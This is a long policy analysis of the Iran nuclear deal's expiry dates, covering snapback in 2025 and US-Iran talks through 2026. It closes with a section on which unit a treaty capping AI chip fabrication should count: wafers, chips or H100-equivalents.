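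The negotiators never settled whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. In the interim agreement of November 2013, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, they wrote that Iran would enjoy "its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", but they mentioned "a mutually defined enrichment programme" in a separate sentence. Iran could read the first phrase as including enrichment, and the United States could disagree.

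The negotiators used nearly the same formula in paragraph iv of the 2015 deal but added a promise that, after successful implementation, the other powers would treat Iran's nuclear programme "in the same manner" as that of any NPT member without nuclear weapons. In paragraph xi they wrote that nothing in the deal should set a precedent for any other state.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, calls this a "striking inconsistency". The Center, a Washington think tank, read the two paragraphs together as a tacit admission that Iran could enrich uranium, even though governments still disagreed about whether the NPT gave it the right to. It also expected countries that had given up enrichment, such as the United Arab Emirates, to demand the same terms.

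The promise of equal treatment and the clause denying a precedent are consistent on paper, since the first is about how to treat Iran and the second is about everyone else. But the Emirates can still ask why Iran got better terms. And although Iran did not win recognition of a right to enrich, the promise gave it much of the benefit of such recognition, because it concerned how other governments would behave.

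### Acceptance of an industrial programme

The deal's text gives good support to the political version of the charge. The preface describes the limits as "initial", to be followed by "a commercial programme for exclusively peaceful purposes". The Security Council was to stop considering Iran's nuclear programme after ten years. In paragraph 26, the participants ruled out new nuclear-related sanctions by the UN or the EU, with no end date.

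Suppose Iran had opened a plant in 2032 with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year, enriching uranium to reactor grade with inspectors present. A European government that wanted to punish Iran for this would have had to go back on its word, because it and the other powers had agreed in advance to such a plant, which goes further than letting a restriction lapse.

As supporters can point out, the preface attributes the hope for an expanding programme to Iran ("Iran envisions"), while the six powers only expected to gain confidence in the programme over time. But the powers had no way to delay the end of the limits if they did not gain that confidence.

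US policy had changed as well. In *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, Rademaker asked why Washington would ease its long-standing effort to keep Iran from the threshold of making nuclear weapons. The opening statement at a July hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2015) questioned whether constraints lasting ten years or so were worth permanent sanctions relief. Kissinger and Shultz had already complained of the same imbalance, in a passage reposted as madisdead's *Mixing shrewd diplomacy* (2015). They added that Iran could break the agreement on its own, while restoring effective sanctions would take many countries acting together.

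It is less clear that the expiry dates legitimised the later expansion. The 2013 interim agreement already provided for a final deal that would include enrichment and last "for a period to be agreed upon". FDD (2014) complained, eight months before the final deal, that the White House had given in during the 2013 talks to demands from Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, that an agreement neither cut enrichment capacity nor rule out an industrial-size programme. If FDD was right, the United States made the important concession before the parties agreed how long the limits would last.

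The negotiators could also have ended the cap on centrifuges after ten years without promising equal treatment or ruling out new sanctions. Each government would then have been free to object to what Iran built next. The parties to a cap on chip fabrication could likewise set an end date without stating that unlimited production will be acceptable afterwards, and they could add that the cap's expiry does not imply this.

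It is uncertain how much the promise would have constrained anyone. Nephew told the Senate committee that a later president could still abandon the agreement and declare Iran's programme a concern, or use force, although the diplomacy would depend on the circumstances. In August 2015, the Carnegie Endowment warned that Iran might exercise its rights after the restrictions ended in ways that other countries found "provocative". It assumed that those countries would not treat a lawful expansion as normal.

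They would have had fewer tools by then, however, because snapback would have expired and many companies would have had business in Iran to protect. Nephew argued that trade would restrain Iran too, because its leaders would have to explain to the public why they were risking a recovering economy for a nuclear programme larger than the country needed. He also noted that the United States was keeping its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights abuses, which it could enforce against foreign banks.

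### Waiting instead of cheating

FDD argued that Iran had an incentive to wait until 2031, when it could have a much larger programme without breaking any rule, rather than cheat in 2020 and risk sanctions and perhaps an attack. Iran could improve its centrifuges while it waited. Kissinger and Shultz expected it to do so and then quickly deploy machines with at least five times the capacity, according to the excerpt in Independent Women's *Marie Harf on Henry Kissinger* (2015). The Bipartisan Policy Center thought that the centrifuges Iran could start building after year 8 would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the first set of limits ended.

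The timetable did make later expansion possible. It also gave Iran a reason to comply for ten or fifteen years, which was what the other powers wanted from it. Critics objected to what would happen after that, and supporters' main reply was that inspections would continue.

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can get access to a site within 24 hours of asking, or within two hours if they are already on site, as the Arms Control Association explains. Nephew said that the IAEA would see more of Iran's programme than international rules normally allow until about 2040, and that other countries would respond if Iran pulled out of its inspection agreements. An analysis of the April 2015 framework published by the Washington Institute treated monitoring as more important than the cuts to the programme. But it supported the deal only if nobody could block the response to a violation and the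 powers set the penalties in advance.

Netanyahu answered that "inspectors document violations; they don't stop them", and cited North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and had a bomb within a few years. This objection becomes stronger as breakout time shrinks. Nephew acknowledged that the deal's dispute process might take 80 days, which he thought was acceptable with a one-year breakout time. He expected breakout to take six to twelve months in years 11 to 15.

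After the stockpile cap ended in 2031, Iran could have kept so much reactor-grade uranium that enriching it for a bomb would take only about 1,300 more separative work units (SWU). A plant with a capacity of about 6,000 SWU a year could do that in 80 days, and Iran planned to have more than twice that capacity by January 2029. Inspectors would probably have detected the attempt early, but Iran could have finished enriching before the diplomatic procedure ended. Nephew recognised that sanctions would be no use against such a fast threat, and said he would favour military force against a secret weapons programme close to breakout.

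#### The size of the planned programme

Netanyahu said that Khamenei wanted 190,000 centrifuges, but he seems to have confused the number of machines with their output. Chin and Lincy describe an October 2015 letter in which Khamenei called for a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. About 36,000 IR-6 centrifuges could provide that, at 5.25 SWU a year each.

They calculated that this would be enough for about 47 bombs a year, assuming 4,000 SWU for each. With the 5,200 SWU used for the breakout estimates above, the number is about 36. Iran could produce material for one bomb in ten days from natural uranium, so it could not have produced an "entire arsenal" within weeks that way. If it accumulated around 13 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium hexafluoride after the stockpile cap ended, it could make enough material for twelve bombs in a month.

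A programme of this size would not by itself have proved that Iran wanted weapons. Enriching a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes somewhat more than 100,000 SWU, so 190,000 SWU a year would fuel fewer than two such reactors. But Russia could keep supplying both reactors and their fuel, and a Russian company began building a second reactor at Iran's Bushehr site in 2017. Iran therefore had a weak commercial case for enriching on that scale unless it wanted to stop relying on foreign fuel, which its leaders might reasonably have wanted after years of sanctions.

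Iran's behaviour in the first years doesn't settle the question either. In July 2017 Chin and Lincy found that Iran was mostly keeping to the nuclear limits, although it was testing them and had twice exceeded its cap of 130 tonnes of heavy water. Iran would have behaved this way whether it was waiting for the limits to expire or was content with the bargain.

### Whether longer limits were available

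The Obama administration usually replied to its critics by asking what they would do instead. A State Department spokeswoman said she "didn't hear a lot of alternatives" from Kissinger and Shultz. After Netanyahu's speech, Obama said that without a deal Iran would immediately accelerate its programme, with no constraints and no outside insight into it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Netanyahu knocks U.S. tack* (2015). If so, rejecting a deal because its limits ended in ten years would have left Iran without limits immediately.

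Much of the disagreement comes from whether the deal is compared with Iran's existing obligations or with what Iran was doing. Iran was already under an order to stop enriching, with no end date, and the deal replaced it with something weaker. But Iran had built nearly 20,000 centrifuges under that order, so a cap of 5,060 that it would observe was a large gain. The comparison with Iran's conduct is the better one for judging the deal, because the older restriction had not restrained Iran. The interim deal had frozen the programme since 2013, as Obama noted in remarks published by The Iran Primer, and Nephew said that Iran would not accept the interim deal as permanent.

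Netanyahu rejected both options and wanted "a much better deal". He proposed keeping the restrictions until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, its support for terrorism and its threats to destroy Israel. He argued that if Iran walked away from the talks, the other powers should call its bluff, because it needed an agreement more than they did. His proposal avoids limits that expire while the danger remains. But none of his three conditions concerned Iran's nuclear work, and he did not say who would decide when Iran had met them.

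Nephew, who took part in the talks, would have preferred restrictions lasting several decades, but he saw "no scenario" in which Iran would give up a serious nuclear programme for that long, because its own security services would ask what the years of sanctions had been for. He also thought that Iran had come to see itself as defending enrichment on behalf of all countries without nuclear weapons.

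His testimony is good evidence that Iran would have refused a permanent limit, although he was defending an agreement he had helped to negotiate. It is weaker evidence that Iran would have accepted no more than fifteen years, since he also described how Iran had abandoned several "redlines" under pressure, including its demands for unrestricted research and for sanctions relief before it had done anything. He said that negotiators could discover Iran's real limits only by testing its demands. Perhaps they could have got twenty years, the length of the enrichment suspension that the two governments argued over in 2026.

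The two men also disagreed about how much more pressure sanctions could apply. Nephew argued that sanctions were losing their force by 2013. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel, importers were reluctant to cut their purchases from Iran further, and the programme kept growing although Iran's economy had shrunk by 6.6%. Netanyahu, speaking in 2015, pointed out that the oil price had since collapsed. Cheaper oil hurt Iran and made it easier for importers to buy elsewhere, so his argument for waiting was stronger than it would have been in 2013. But the sanctions depended on other countries, and Nephew did not believe those countries would keep cooperating if Washington rejected a deal they supported.

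#### Extending the limits later

Supporters also replied that a later government could negotiate an extension. *The Iran Deal*, published on Arms Control Wonk in 2015, compared the agreement with SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet arms accord, which was also meant to hold until the parties could negotiate a new treaty. SALT I lapsed in 1977 after five years, but both governments continued to observe it.

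SALT I is a weaker precedent for extending the Iran deal's limits than it looks, because it limited both sides and so gave each a reason to keep the other bound. The 2015 nuclear limits applied only to Iran, so the other powers would have had to offer something new in exchange for an extension. They had already given most of the sanctions relief in January 2016, and the United States was to seek the repeal of its nuclear sanctions laws in October 2023. Their bargaining position would therefore have been better before 2023 than when the main limits were about to end.

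The deal did provide a place to negotiate, because foreign ministers were to meet at least every two years and could decide by consensus. Even some of the deal's opponents hoped for an extension. AIPAC's 2018 leaflet recommended extending the restrictions that were due to end and did not call for the United States to withdraw.

### Forecasts and the evidence that would decide them

The wording of the deal and the NPT settles what Iran could lawfully do and what the other powers had promised. The other arguments were forecasts about the years after the main limits ended. The table lists evidence that would have helped decide them.

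| Forecast | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Iran would comply until the limits ended, then move to the nuclear threshold (FDD) | Enrichment far beyond the needs of reactors without foreign fuel; large stocks of highly enriched uranium | Growth in step with new reactors; continued purchases of foreign fuel; ratification of the Additional Protocol |
| Other governments would accept the expansion (Netanyahu) | No penalties after a large but lawful build-up | New sanctions or military threats over activity the deal allowed |
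| Other countries would seek the same capability (Bipartisan Policy Center, Trump) | Governments citing Iran's terms when they negotiate their own nuclear agreements | The Emirates and others continuing to go without enrichment |
| Iran would agree to longer limits (supporters of the deal) | An extension signed while all sides were still complying | Refusal of a serious offer of further sanctions relief |

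The American withdrawal in 2018 undermined most of these tests. Iran later expanded its programme under a deal that the United States had already left, so the expansion is weak evidence of what Iran would have done if everyone had complied until the limits ended. Trump said that documents Israel had published the week before his speech were "definitive proof" that Iran had lied about wanting only a peaceful programme, but by his own description they concerned Iran's past pursuit of nuclear weapons. That past is a good reason to distrust Iran's assurances, but testing FDD's forecast would require records of what Iran's leaders intended to do with the larger programme after 2031.

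## What happened as the dates arrived, 2018 to 2026

Most of the Iran deal's limits on enrichment stopped working years before they were due to end. The United States left the deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years into a ten-year cap on centrifuges, and Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019. Some of the UN's restrictions lasted until their end dates. As the October 2025 end date for others approached, three European governments used their power to restore UN sanctions, after holding it back for six years.

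### The attempt to remove the dates

Donald Trump's administration first tried to remove the expiry dates without leaving the deal. In October 2017 two Republican senators, Bob Corker and Tom Cotton, outlined a law with no end date that would automatically restore American sanctions whenever Iran's breakout time fell below one year.

Iran's expansion plan would have triggered those sanctions within months of January 2026, when breakout time was due to fall below a year even if Iran kept to the deal. The sanctions would have penalised Iran for an expansion the other powers had approved. They would also have contradicted paragraph 26 of the deal, in which the US administration promised not to reimpose them.

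The rule also needed an agreed estimate of breakout time, which nobody can observe directly. Published estimates of breakout time under Iran's plan already ranged from four months to about six. An administration that wanted to restore sanctions could have chosen assumptions that would trigger them.

The senators' outline never became law. In January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions relief for what he said was the last time, and gave European governments until May to help make the limits permanent. American and European diplomats discussed a supplementary agreement, but could not agree on what should happen when the limits ended. The Europeans could not extend Iran's obligations without its consent, and they had ruled out new EU nuclear sanctions in paragraph 26 of the deal. Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018.

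### Withdrawal and Iran's response

American sanctions returned, and Iran lost much of what it had gained from the deal, but it kept to the nuclear limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing some of them, and in July it started to exceed them. The E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom) date Iran's non-compliance from the May announcement (E3 2025), while The Iran Primer dates it from July.

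Iran's Foreign Ministry says this was a lawful response to the American withdrawal, citing paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. Paragraph 26 supports its case better because it includes Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. Paragraph 36 also allowed a party to stop, but only after taking its complaint through the deal's dispute process. According to the E3, Iran did not start that process until July 2020, more than a year after it stopped implementing its commitments.

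The E3 had started the process themselves in January 2020. They spent much of 2021 and 2022 trying to bring both Iran and the United States back into compliance, and they say Iran refused two draft agreements, in March and August 2022.

In a letter to the UN on 8 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany (the E3) described how far Iran had exceeded the limits. Iran had enriched uranium to 60% and produced enriched material at Fordow, and it was running thousands of advanced centrifuges. It had accumulated 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, which the E3 put at more than 40 times the limit. That ratio is correct if the 8,400 kilograms counts only the uranium. If it is the weight of uranium hexafluoride, as the E3 wrote, the stock was 28 times the limit of 300 kilograms.

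Iran had also withdrawn from almost all the extra monitoring, including the Additional Protocol. The monitoring of centrifuge parts and uranium ore was meant to outlast the caps, but it failed along with them because both depended on Iran's cooperation.

### The restrictions that reached their dates

The UN's controls on conventional arms ended on schedule in October 2020, although the United States tried to extend them. When the Security Council refused an extension that August, the United States claimed the right to restore all the old UN sanctions through snapback. The United States (2020) argued that its withdrawal had affected only a "non-binding political arrangement" and could not change its rights under the Council's resolution. The resolution does name the United States as a participant in the deal, but most Council members did not accept that a government could leave the deal and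 still enforce it. The Council took no action on the American claim.

The missile restrictions lapsed in October 2023. Valerie Lincy, who directs the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told The Iran Primer that she expected little immediate effect, because Iran had long ignored the restrictions and many of the names on the sanctions list were out of date. She was more concerned that the lapse would give other countries "a sense that the floor on restrictions against Iran has dropped" at a time when Iran was sending drones to Russia.

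The other steps due that day did not happen. The EU kept its restrictions, the United States did not remove its sanctions, and Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol it was supposed to ratify. The UN restrictions ended because their expiry needed no further decision, whereas the other steps required a government to act.

| Date | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | End of UN controls on conventional arms | They ended, despite American opposition |
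| October 2023 | End of UN missile restrictions; further sanctions relief | The UN restrictions ended; the EU and the United States kept their sanctions |
| January and July 2024 | First relaxation of limits on the IR-6 and IR-8 | No practical effect, because Iran no longer observed the limits |
| October 2025 | End of Resolution 2231, including snapback | The E3 used snapback first; governments dispute the result |
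| January 2026 | End of the cap of 5,060 centrifuges | No practical effect; Iran had abandoned the cap years earlier |

### How snapback worked

The full snapback procedure, in the UN Security Council's resolution and the deal attached to it, had five steps:

1. A party took its complaint to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both had another 15 days. The Commission then had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
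3. If the party was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance".
4. Any Council member could propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to.
5. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution within thirty days of the notification, six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight, Greenwich Mean Time.

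The whole procedure took up to 65 days, unless the parties agreed to extend the early stages. During the last 30 days, the complaining party could stop it by telling the Council that the problem had been resolved.

The third step depended only on what the complaining party believed, so Iran could not stop the thirty-day countdown by disputing the facts. The resolution in the last step needed nine of fifteen votes, and Britain or France could veto it.

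But snapback was hard to use for anything short of a crisis. Unless the Council decided otherwise, it would restore all the provisions of the six old resolutions together, including the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran had said it would treat even a partial return as grounds to abandon its commitments. Using snapback would probably have ended the deal while the E3 still hoped to revive it.

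#### The power's own expiry date

Snapback was due to expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, but under paragraph 9 the ten-year termination would not take place if the old sanctions had already returned. The restored resolutions had no end date, so a party that used snapback in the last weeks could replace restrictions that were about to expire with ones that would last until the Council voted to remove them.

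The six powers had expected this deadline to cause trouble. On 14 July 2015, the day they concluded the deal, they and the EU's foreign policy chief wrote to the UN Secretary-General that after ten years they would seek a new resolution extending snapback for another five. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2015) describes the letter. AFP's *Iran to remain under threat of sanctions for 15 years* (2015) treats it as a commitment, but it was not legally binding, according to a news report from that week preserved by News Sniffer.

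Russia and China joined in the promise, which would have kept snapback available until October 2030. The Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and could have included the extra five years in it. But Security Council Report noted at the time that Iran was determined for the deal to end its status as a problem on the Council's agenda. The powers settled for a letter that Iran did not sign, so they would have to find the votes for the extension ten years later.

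### The decision of August and September 2025

By the summer of 2025, the E3 had only until about 17 September to notify the Council if the sanctions were to return before 18 October. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June, and Iran was no longer allowing inspections. Nobody outside Iran could account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

In their August letter, the E3 offered Iran a "limited extension" of the relevant parts of Resolution 2231. In return, Iran would have to resume negotiations and address the most urgent concerns about the transparency and extent of its programme. The extension would have given diplomats more time while keeping snapback available. The E3 set a deadline of the end of August and reported that Iran had not answered.

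The E3 made the offer to Iran. The Council could legally have extended the resolution without Iran's consent, but Russia or China could have vetoed an extension, and would have been much less likely to do so if Iran had agreed. Iran had an obvious reason to refuse, because without an extension the threat of snapback would be gone in ten weeks unless the E3 carried it out.

The E3 sent the notification on 28 August. In it, they repeated that they wanted a diplomatic solution and left the extension offer open for the remaining thirty days.

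On 19 September the Council voted down the resolution required by the procedure, which would have kept the old sanctions from returning. If it had passed, UN restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme would have ended a month later, on the October expiry date. The Jewish Virtual Library has a copy of the draft.

Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, until 18 April 2026, that could be extended further. Their draft, as summarised in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), welcomed a recent agreement between Iran and the IAEA and urged everyone to resume negotiations. Its general purpose was the same as the European offer's, but it encouraged Iran to cooperate, whereas the E3 had demanded steps in return. The Council rejected it on 26 September. Under Resolution 2231, the old sanctions came back when 27 September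 ended, twenty days before the power to restore them this way would have expired.

The October expiry date seems to explain why the E3 acted in August, though the war and the missing uranium seem to have made them more willing to act. The loss of inspections after the June war was new and serious, but the E3 also cited more than 60 IAEA reports of Iranian breaches over six years, and they had not used snapback in any of those years. Their letter opened with the expiry date, and they argued that they could not let the Council's decisions lapse without a new agreement. They were also willing to wait if Iran accepted an extension.

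### Whether Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October

Iran rejects the whole procedure. In October 2025 its Foreign Ministry argued that the E3 had bypassed the deal's dispute process and that their notification had no legal effect. It cited the September votes as evidence of an "absence of consensus" in the Council on whether the notification was valid. It also argued that the Council had confirmed in 2020 that the United States could not use snapback after leaving the deal. Russia and China support Iran's position. All three hold that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, the old sanctions stayed cancelled, and the Council finished with the matter.

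The E3 and the United States hold that the old resolutions have applied again since the end of 27 September, so under paragraph 9 the October expiry never took effect. In their view, Iran is again required to stop enriching uranium, with no end date.

The argument about consensus is weak because the negotiators designed snapback to restore sanctions if the Council could not agree. The comparison with the American attempt to trigger snapback in 2020 is also weak, because the E3, unlike the United States, had stayed in the deal.

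Iran's complaint about the dispute process is more substantial, because paragraph 37 required a party to describe its efforts to exhaust that process before the Council acted. The E3 replied that they had activated it in January 2020 and that the talks that followed had lasted years, far longer than required. If they had needed to start again on 28 August 2025, the first 35 days would have ended on 2 October and the next 30 on 1 November, two weeks after snapback was due to expire. When a procedure has its own end date, the accused party has a strong reason to dispute whether each stage has begun.

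Both sides agree that Resolution 2231's arrangements no longer apply. They disagree about what replaced them, and governments that accept different answers have different obligations to enforce sanctions. The Security Council cannot easily settle this with a clarifying resolution, because its permanent members hold opposing views.

### Twenty years or five

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Before the war, the United States had demanded that Iran give up enrichment permanently. After a ceasefire, American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April and were again bargaining over how many years limits on enrichment should last.

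According to US officials quoted in the New York Times, Vice President JD Vance's team asked Iran to suspend enrichment for 20 years. US and Iranian officials told the newspaper that Iran offered five. Davenport (2026) describes both accounts in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* confirmed the American request through its own sources, who described the Iranian counter-offer only as a "single digit" number of years. The five-year figure therefore has less support than the 20-year one, and neither government has published its proposal.

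Mark Dubowitz, who heads the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, immediately objected that "a 20-year moratorium is a sunset provision". He wanted a permanent ban on enrichment and the complete dismantling of Iran's programme, according to Nexstar Media's *US proposed 20-year pause on Iran’s nuclear program in Pakistan talks* (2026). The American proposal was a sunset provision, as he said, but it was much stricter than the 2015 deal in both what it restricted and how long it lasted. Iran would have had no centrifuges enriching uranium until 2046, whereas the 2015 deal allowed 5,060 for ten years and lifted the last of its caps in 2031.

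A five-year suspension beginning in 2026 would have ended in 2031, within months of when the old deal's last caps were due to expire. Iran was therefore reportedly willing to stop enriching uranium completely for a time, but not to accept restrictions that lasted much beyond the end date it had agreed to in 2015.

Trump moved between the two American positions. On 14 April he said he disliked the 20-year limit and did not want Iran "to feel like they have a win". Davenport and Rostampour (2026) report in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* that a month later he told reporters "twenty years is enough", provided it was "a real 20 years" with a stronger guarantee. Iranian officials would still consider a suspension, but not a 20-year one. After speaking to Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu said they had agreed on dismantling Iran's enrichment sites, which is hard to reconcile with a suspension of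 any length.

#### The stockpile

Both sides treated Iran's existing uranium as a separate dispute, but it affects how much a suspension of any length would achieve. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%. Enriching it to 90%, with tails of 20%, would yield roughly 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for ten bombs. By the formula for separative work, this would take about 560 separative work units (SWU), or 56 per bomb, compared with about 5,200 for a bomb made from natural uranium.

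A hidden hall with 150 IR-6 centrifuges could do 56 SWU in less than four weeks. If Iran kept its uranium at 60% during a 20-year halt, its breakout time would depend mostly on how quickly it could restart or conceal a small number of machines. Axios reported that American negotiators asked Iran to send all its highly enriched uranium abroad, while Iran offered to dilute it under supervision. Either step would have lengthened breakout time considerably, although dilution would have left Iran with material it could enrich again.

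### The memorandum and the talks after it

In June the two governments reached a memorandum of understanding to end the fighting and left the length of any halt to later negotiations. Outlook India dates the signing to 17 June, but AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that US officials who described the text to journalists that day expected it to be signed on 19 June. Raufoglu's *US Officials Disclose Details Of Framework Deal With Iran* also gives 19 June, for a ceremony in Switzerland.

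Under the memorandum, Iran would at least dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. The parties agreed to "discuss the issue of enrichment" as part of a final deal, which they had 60 days to conclude. An earlier draft described by Reuters would have halted enrichment until then. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) called the memorandum "flawed but welcome". In its view, the memorandum did not itself block Iran's routes to a weapon but made it possible to negotiate limits that would.

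Those negotiations produced no final deal before the memorandum expired in mid-August. Fighting had resumed fifteen days after the ceasefire agreement, according to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. Unlike at the October 2025 deadline, neither government stood to lose an important power, so they could let this one pass and continue exchanging proposals through Pakistan and Qatar.

In October Trump was again calling for no enrichment at all. In a television appearance reported by Outlook India, Vance was more concerned about what would happen after Trump left office. He asked whether Iran could rebuild its enrichment capacity "five years from now". That is a reasonable test for a limit on enrichment, but it is hard for any administration to meet because it cannot guarantee that its successor will enforce the limit.

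Several reports from the autumn rest on a single source:

- **31 October:** a draft framework would have Iran send its highly enriched uranium to a third country or reduce its enrichment, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026).
- **9 November:** the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays the claim.
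- **21 November:** Al Arabiya's English service, citing one senior source, reported that talks had stalled and that Washington wanted a written guarantee that Iran would not resume enrichment. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* and Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* both repeat this account, so they do not confirm each other.

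The two Al Arabiya reports are hard to reconcile. The United States may have changed its position within twelve days, or the sources may have described different proposals. If the first report is accurate, the United States was considering the enrichment level that Trump had rejected when he left the 2015 deal, but how long the limit would have lasted is unknown.

Iran, too, worries about how long an agreement would last. In the interview where he described the renewed fighting, Araghchi questioned the value of an agreement that the other side might break within two months. He said he wanted a lasting one and still thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible. By 29 November he had nothing new to announce, according to Asianet Newsable's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US*. Iran was offering to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route it had largely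 closed during the war, within 48 hours if the United States lifted its naval blockade and sanctions. Negotiations on a final agreement would follow.

On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer", although days earlier he had spoken of giving Iran "every chance to make a deal" (National Herald, *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*). He told reporters he wanted a long-term end to the war, not a short-term arrangement (Business Standard, *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*). He has also put off a decision on further action until January (IBTimes UK, *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*). As of early December 2026, the two governments have not agreed on how long Iran should stop enriching uranium, or on whether it should stop at all.

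### What the dates can be blamed for

The main enrichment caps collapsed before their end dates, so this history does not show what would have happened if they had expired on schedule, or whether the dates legitimised later expansion. Iran did not reach January 2026 with 5,060 centrifuges, intact inspections and most sanctions lifted, so it never had to decide from that position how quickly to expand.

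The sunset dates may still have weakened the deal long before they arrived, because Trump gave them as one of his reasons for leaving. Permanent limits would have removed that complaint, but he had others, and Iran might never have signed a permanent deal. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the United States would have stayed if the limits had lasted longer.

The evidence about snapback is better, because its expiry date did force a decision. As long as the E3 could restore sanctions later, they could tolerate Iran's breaches and keep negotiating. In 2025 they had to use snapback, get it extended or lose it, and an extension depended on governments that had reasons to let it expire. If the five extra years promised in 2015 had been part of the resolution, the E3 would not have had to choose by 17 September 2025 and could have waited through the autumn without giving up snapback. They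 would still have had to deal with a damaged nuclear programme and missing uranium.

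## Choosing what a fab cap counts, and how fast it loosens

The unit the treaty counts partly determines how quickly a fab cap loosens. Some units reflect improvements in chips, but none reflects improvements in algorithms, which get more out of every chip.

### What the cap could count

#### Wafers

The simplest unit to cap is the wafer, since TSMC alone has roughly 90% of the capacity at the most advanced nodes. Outsiders can already estimate wafer output fairly well, and inspectors inside the fabs could count it much more accurately. Epoch AI divides the revenue TSMC reports for each process node by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at roughly $20,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for that quarter, and over the year Epoch AI's counts were 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

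A wafer count doesn't capture improvements in what each wafer yields. At advanced nodes, about 50 to 85% of the dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) pass testing, so a fab can produce more working chips from the same number of wafers by making fewer faulty dies. Newer processes and chip designs also get more computing out of the same area of silicon.

A count of all advanced wafers also misses a shift from phone chips to AI chips. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, or 12% of global production by another Epoch AI estimate. If a treaty froze total wafer output at the 2025 level, AI chip production could still grow eight- to tenfold at the expense of phones and computers. This shift has begun, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecasts that AI will take just under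 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Those shares cover one process and include networking chips and server processors, so comparing them with the 10% figure overstates the growth.

A wafer cap would therefore have to apply only to wafers for AI chips. Inspectors would need to know which designs each fab was printing, and chip companies would be reluctant to reveal those designs.

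#### Chips

Inspectors can number and track finished chips, as MIRI's draft agreement already proposes, but manufacturers can put more and more into each chip. TSMC (2026) already makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The 14-reticle package it plans for 2028 would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory, but it would count as one chip if the treaty counted packages.

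A cap on the number of chips can loosen a lot over the length of a typical agreement, because chips improve. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. If governments had capped the number of Nvidia's chips in 2016, the computing power allowed under the cap could have grown roughly 200-fold in nine years.

#### H100-equivalents

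Drafters can avoid this by limiting computing power instead of chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines an H100-equivalent by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Inspectors would count the chips of each model and multiply by that model's TPP.

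A cap in H100-equivalents accounts for better process nodes and bigger packages, but not for the gap between peak and actual performance. Epoch AI notes that this gap depends on software, memory bandwidth and the connections between chips. Engineers can improve all of these without changing a chip's rating.

TPP also undercounts gains from shorter number formats. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits raised performance about tenfold. TPP would have risen only fivefold, because each operation involved half as many bits. If developers learned to train models with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, a chip that does 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones would do four times the useful work with the same TPP.

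TPP is also a better measure for training than for running finished models, which often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead when he estimates how many AI systems a company could run. Under a cap on TPP, designers could build chips with modest processing power and a lot of fast memory.

#### Memory and packaging

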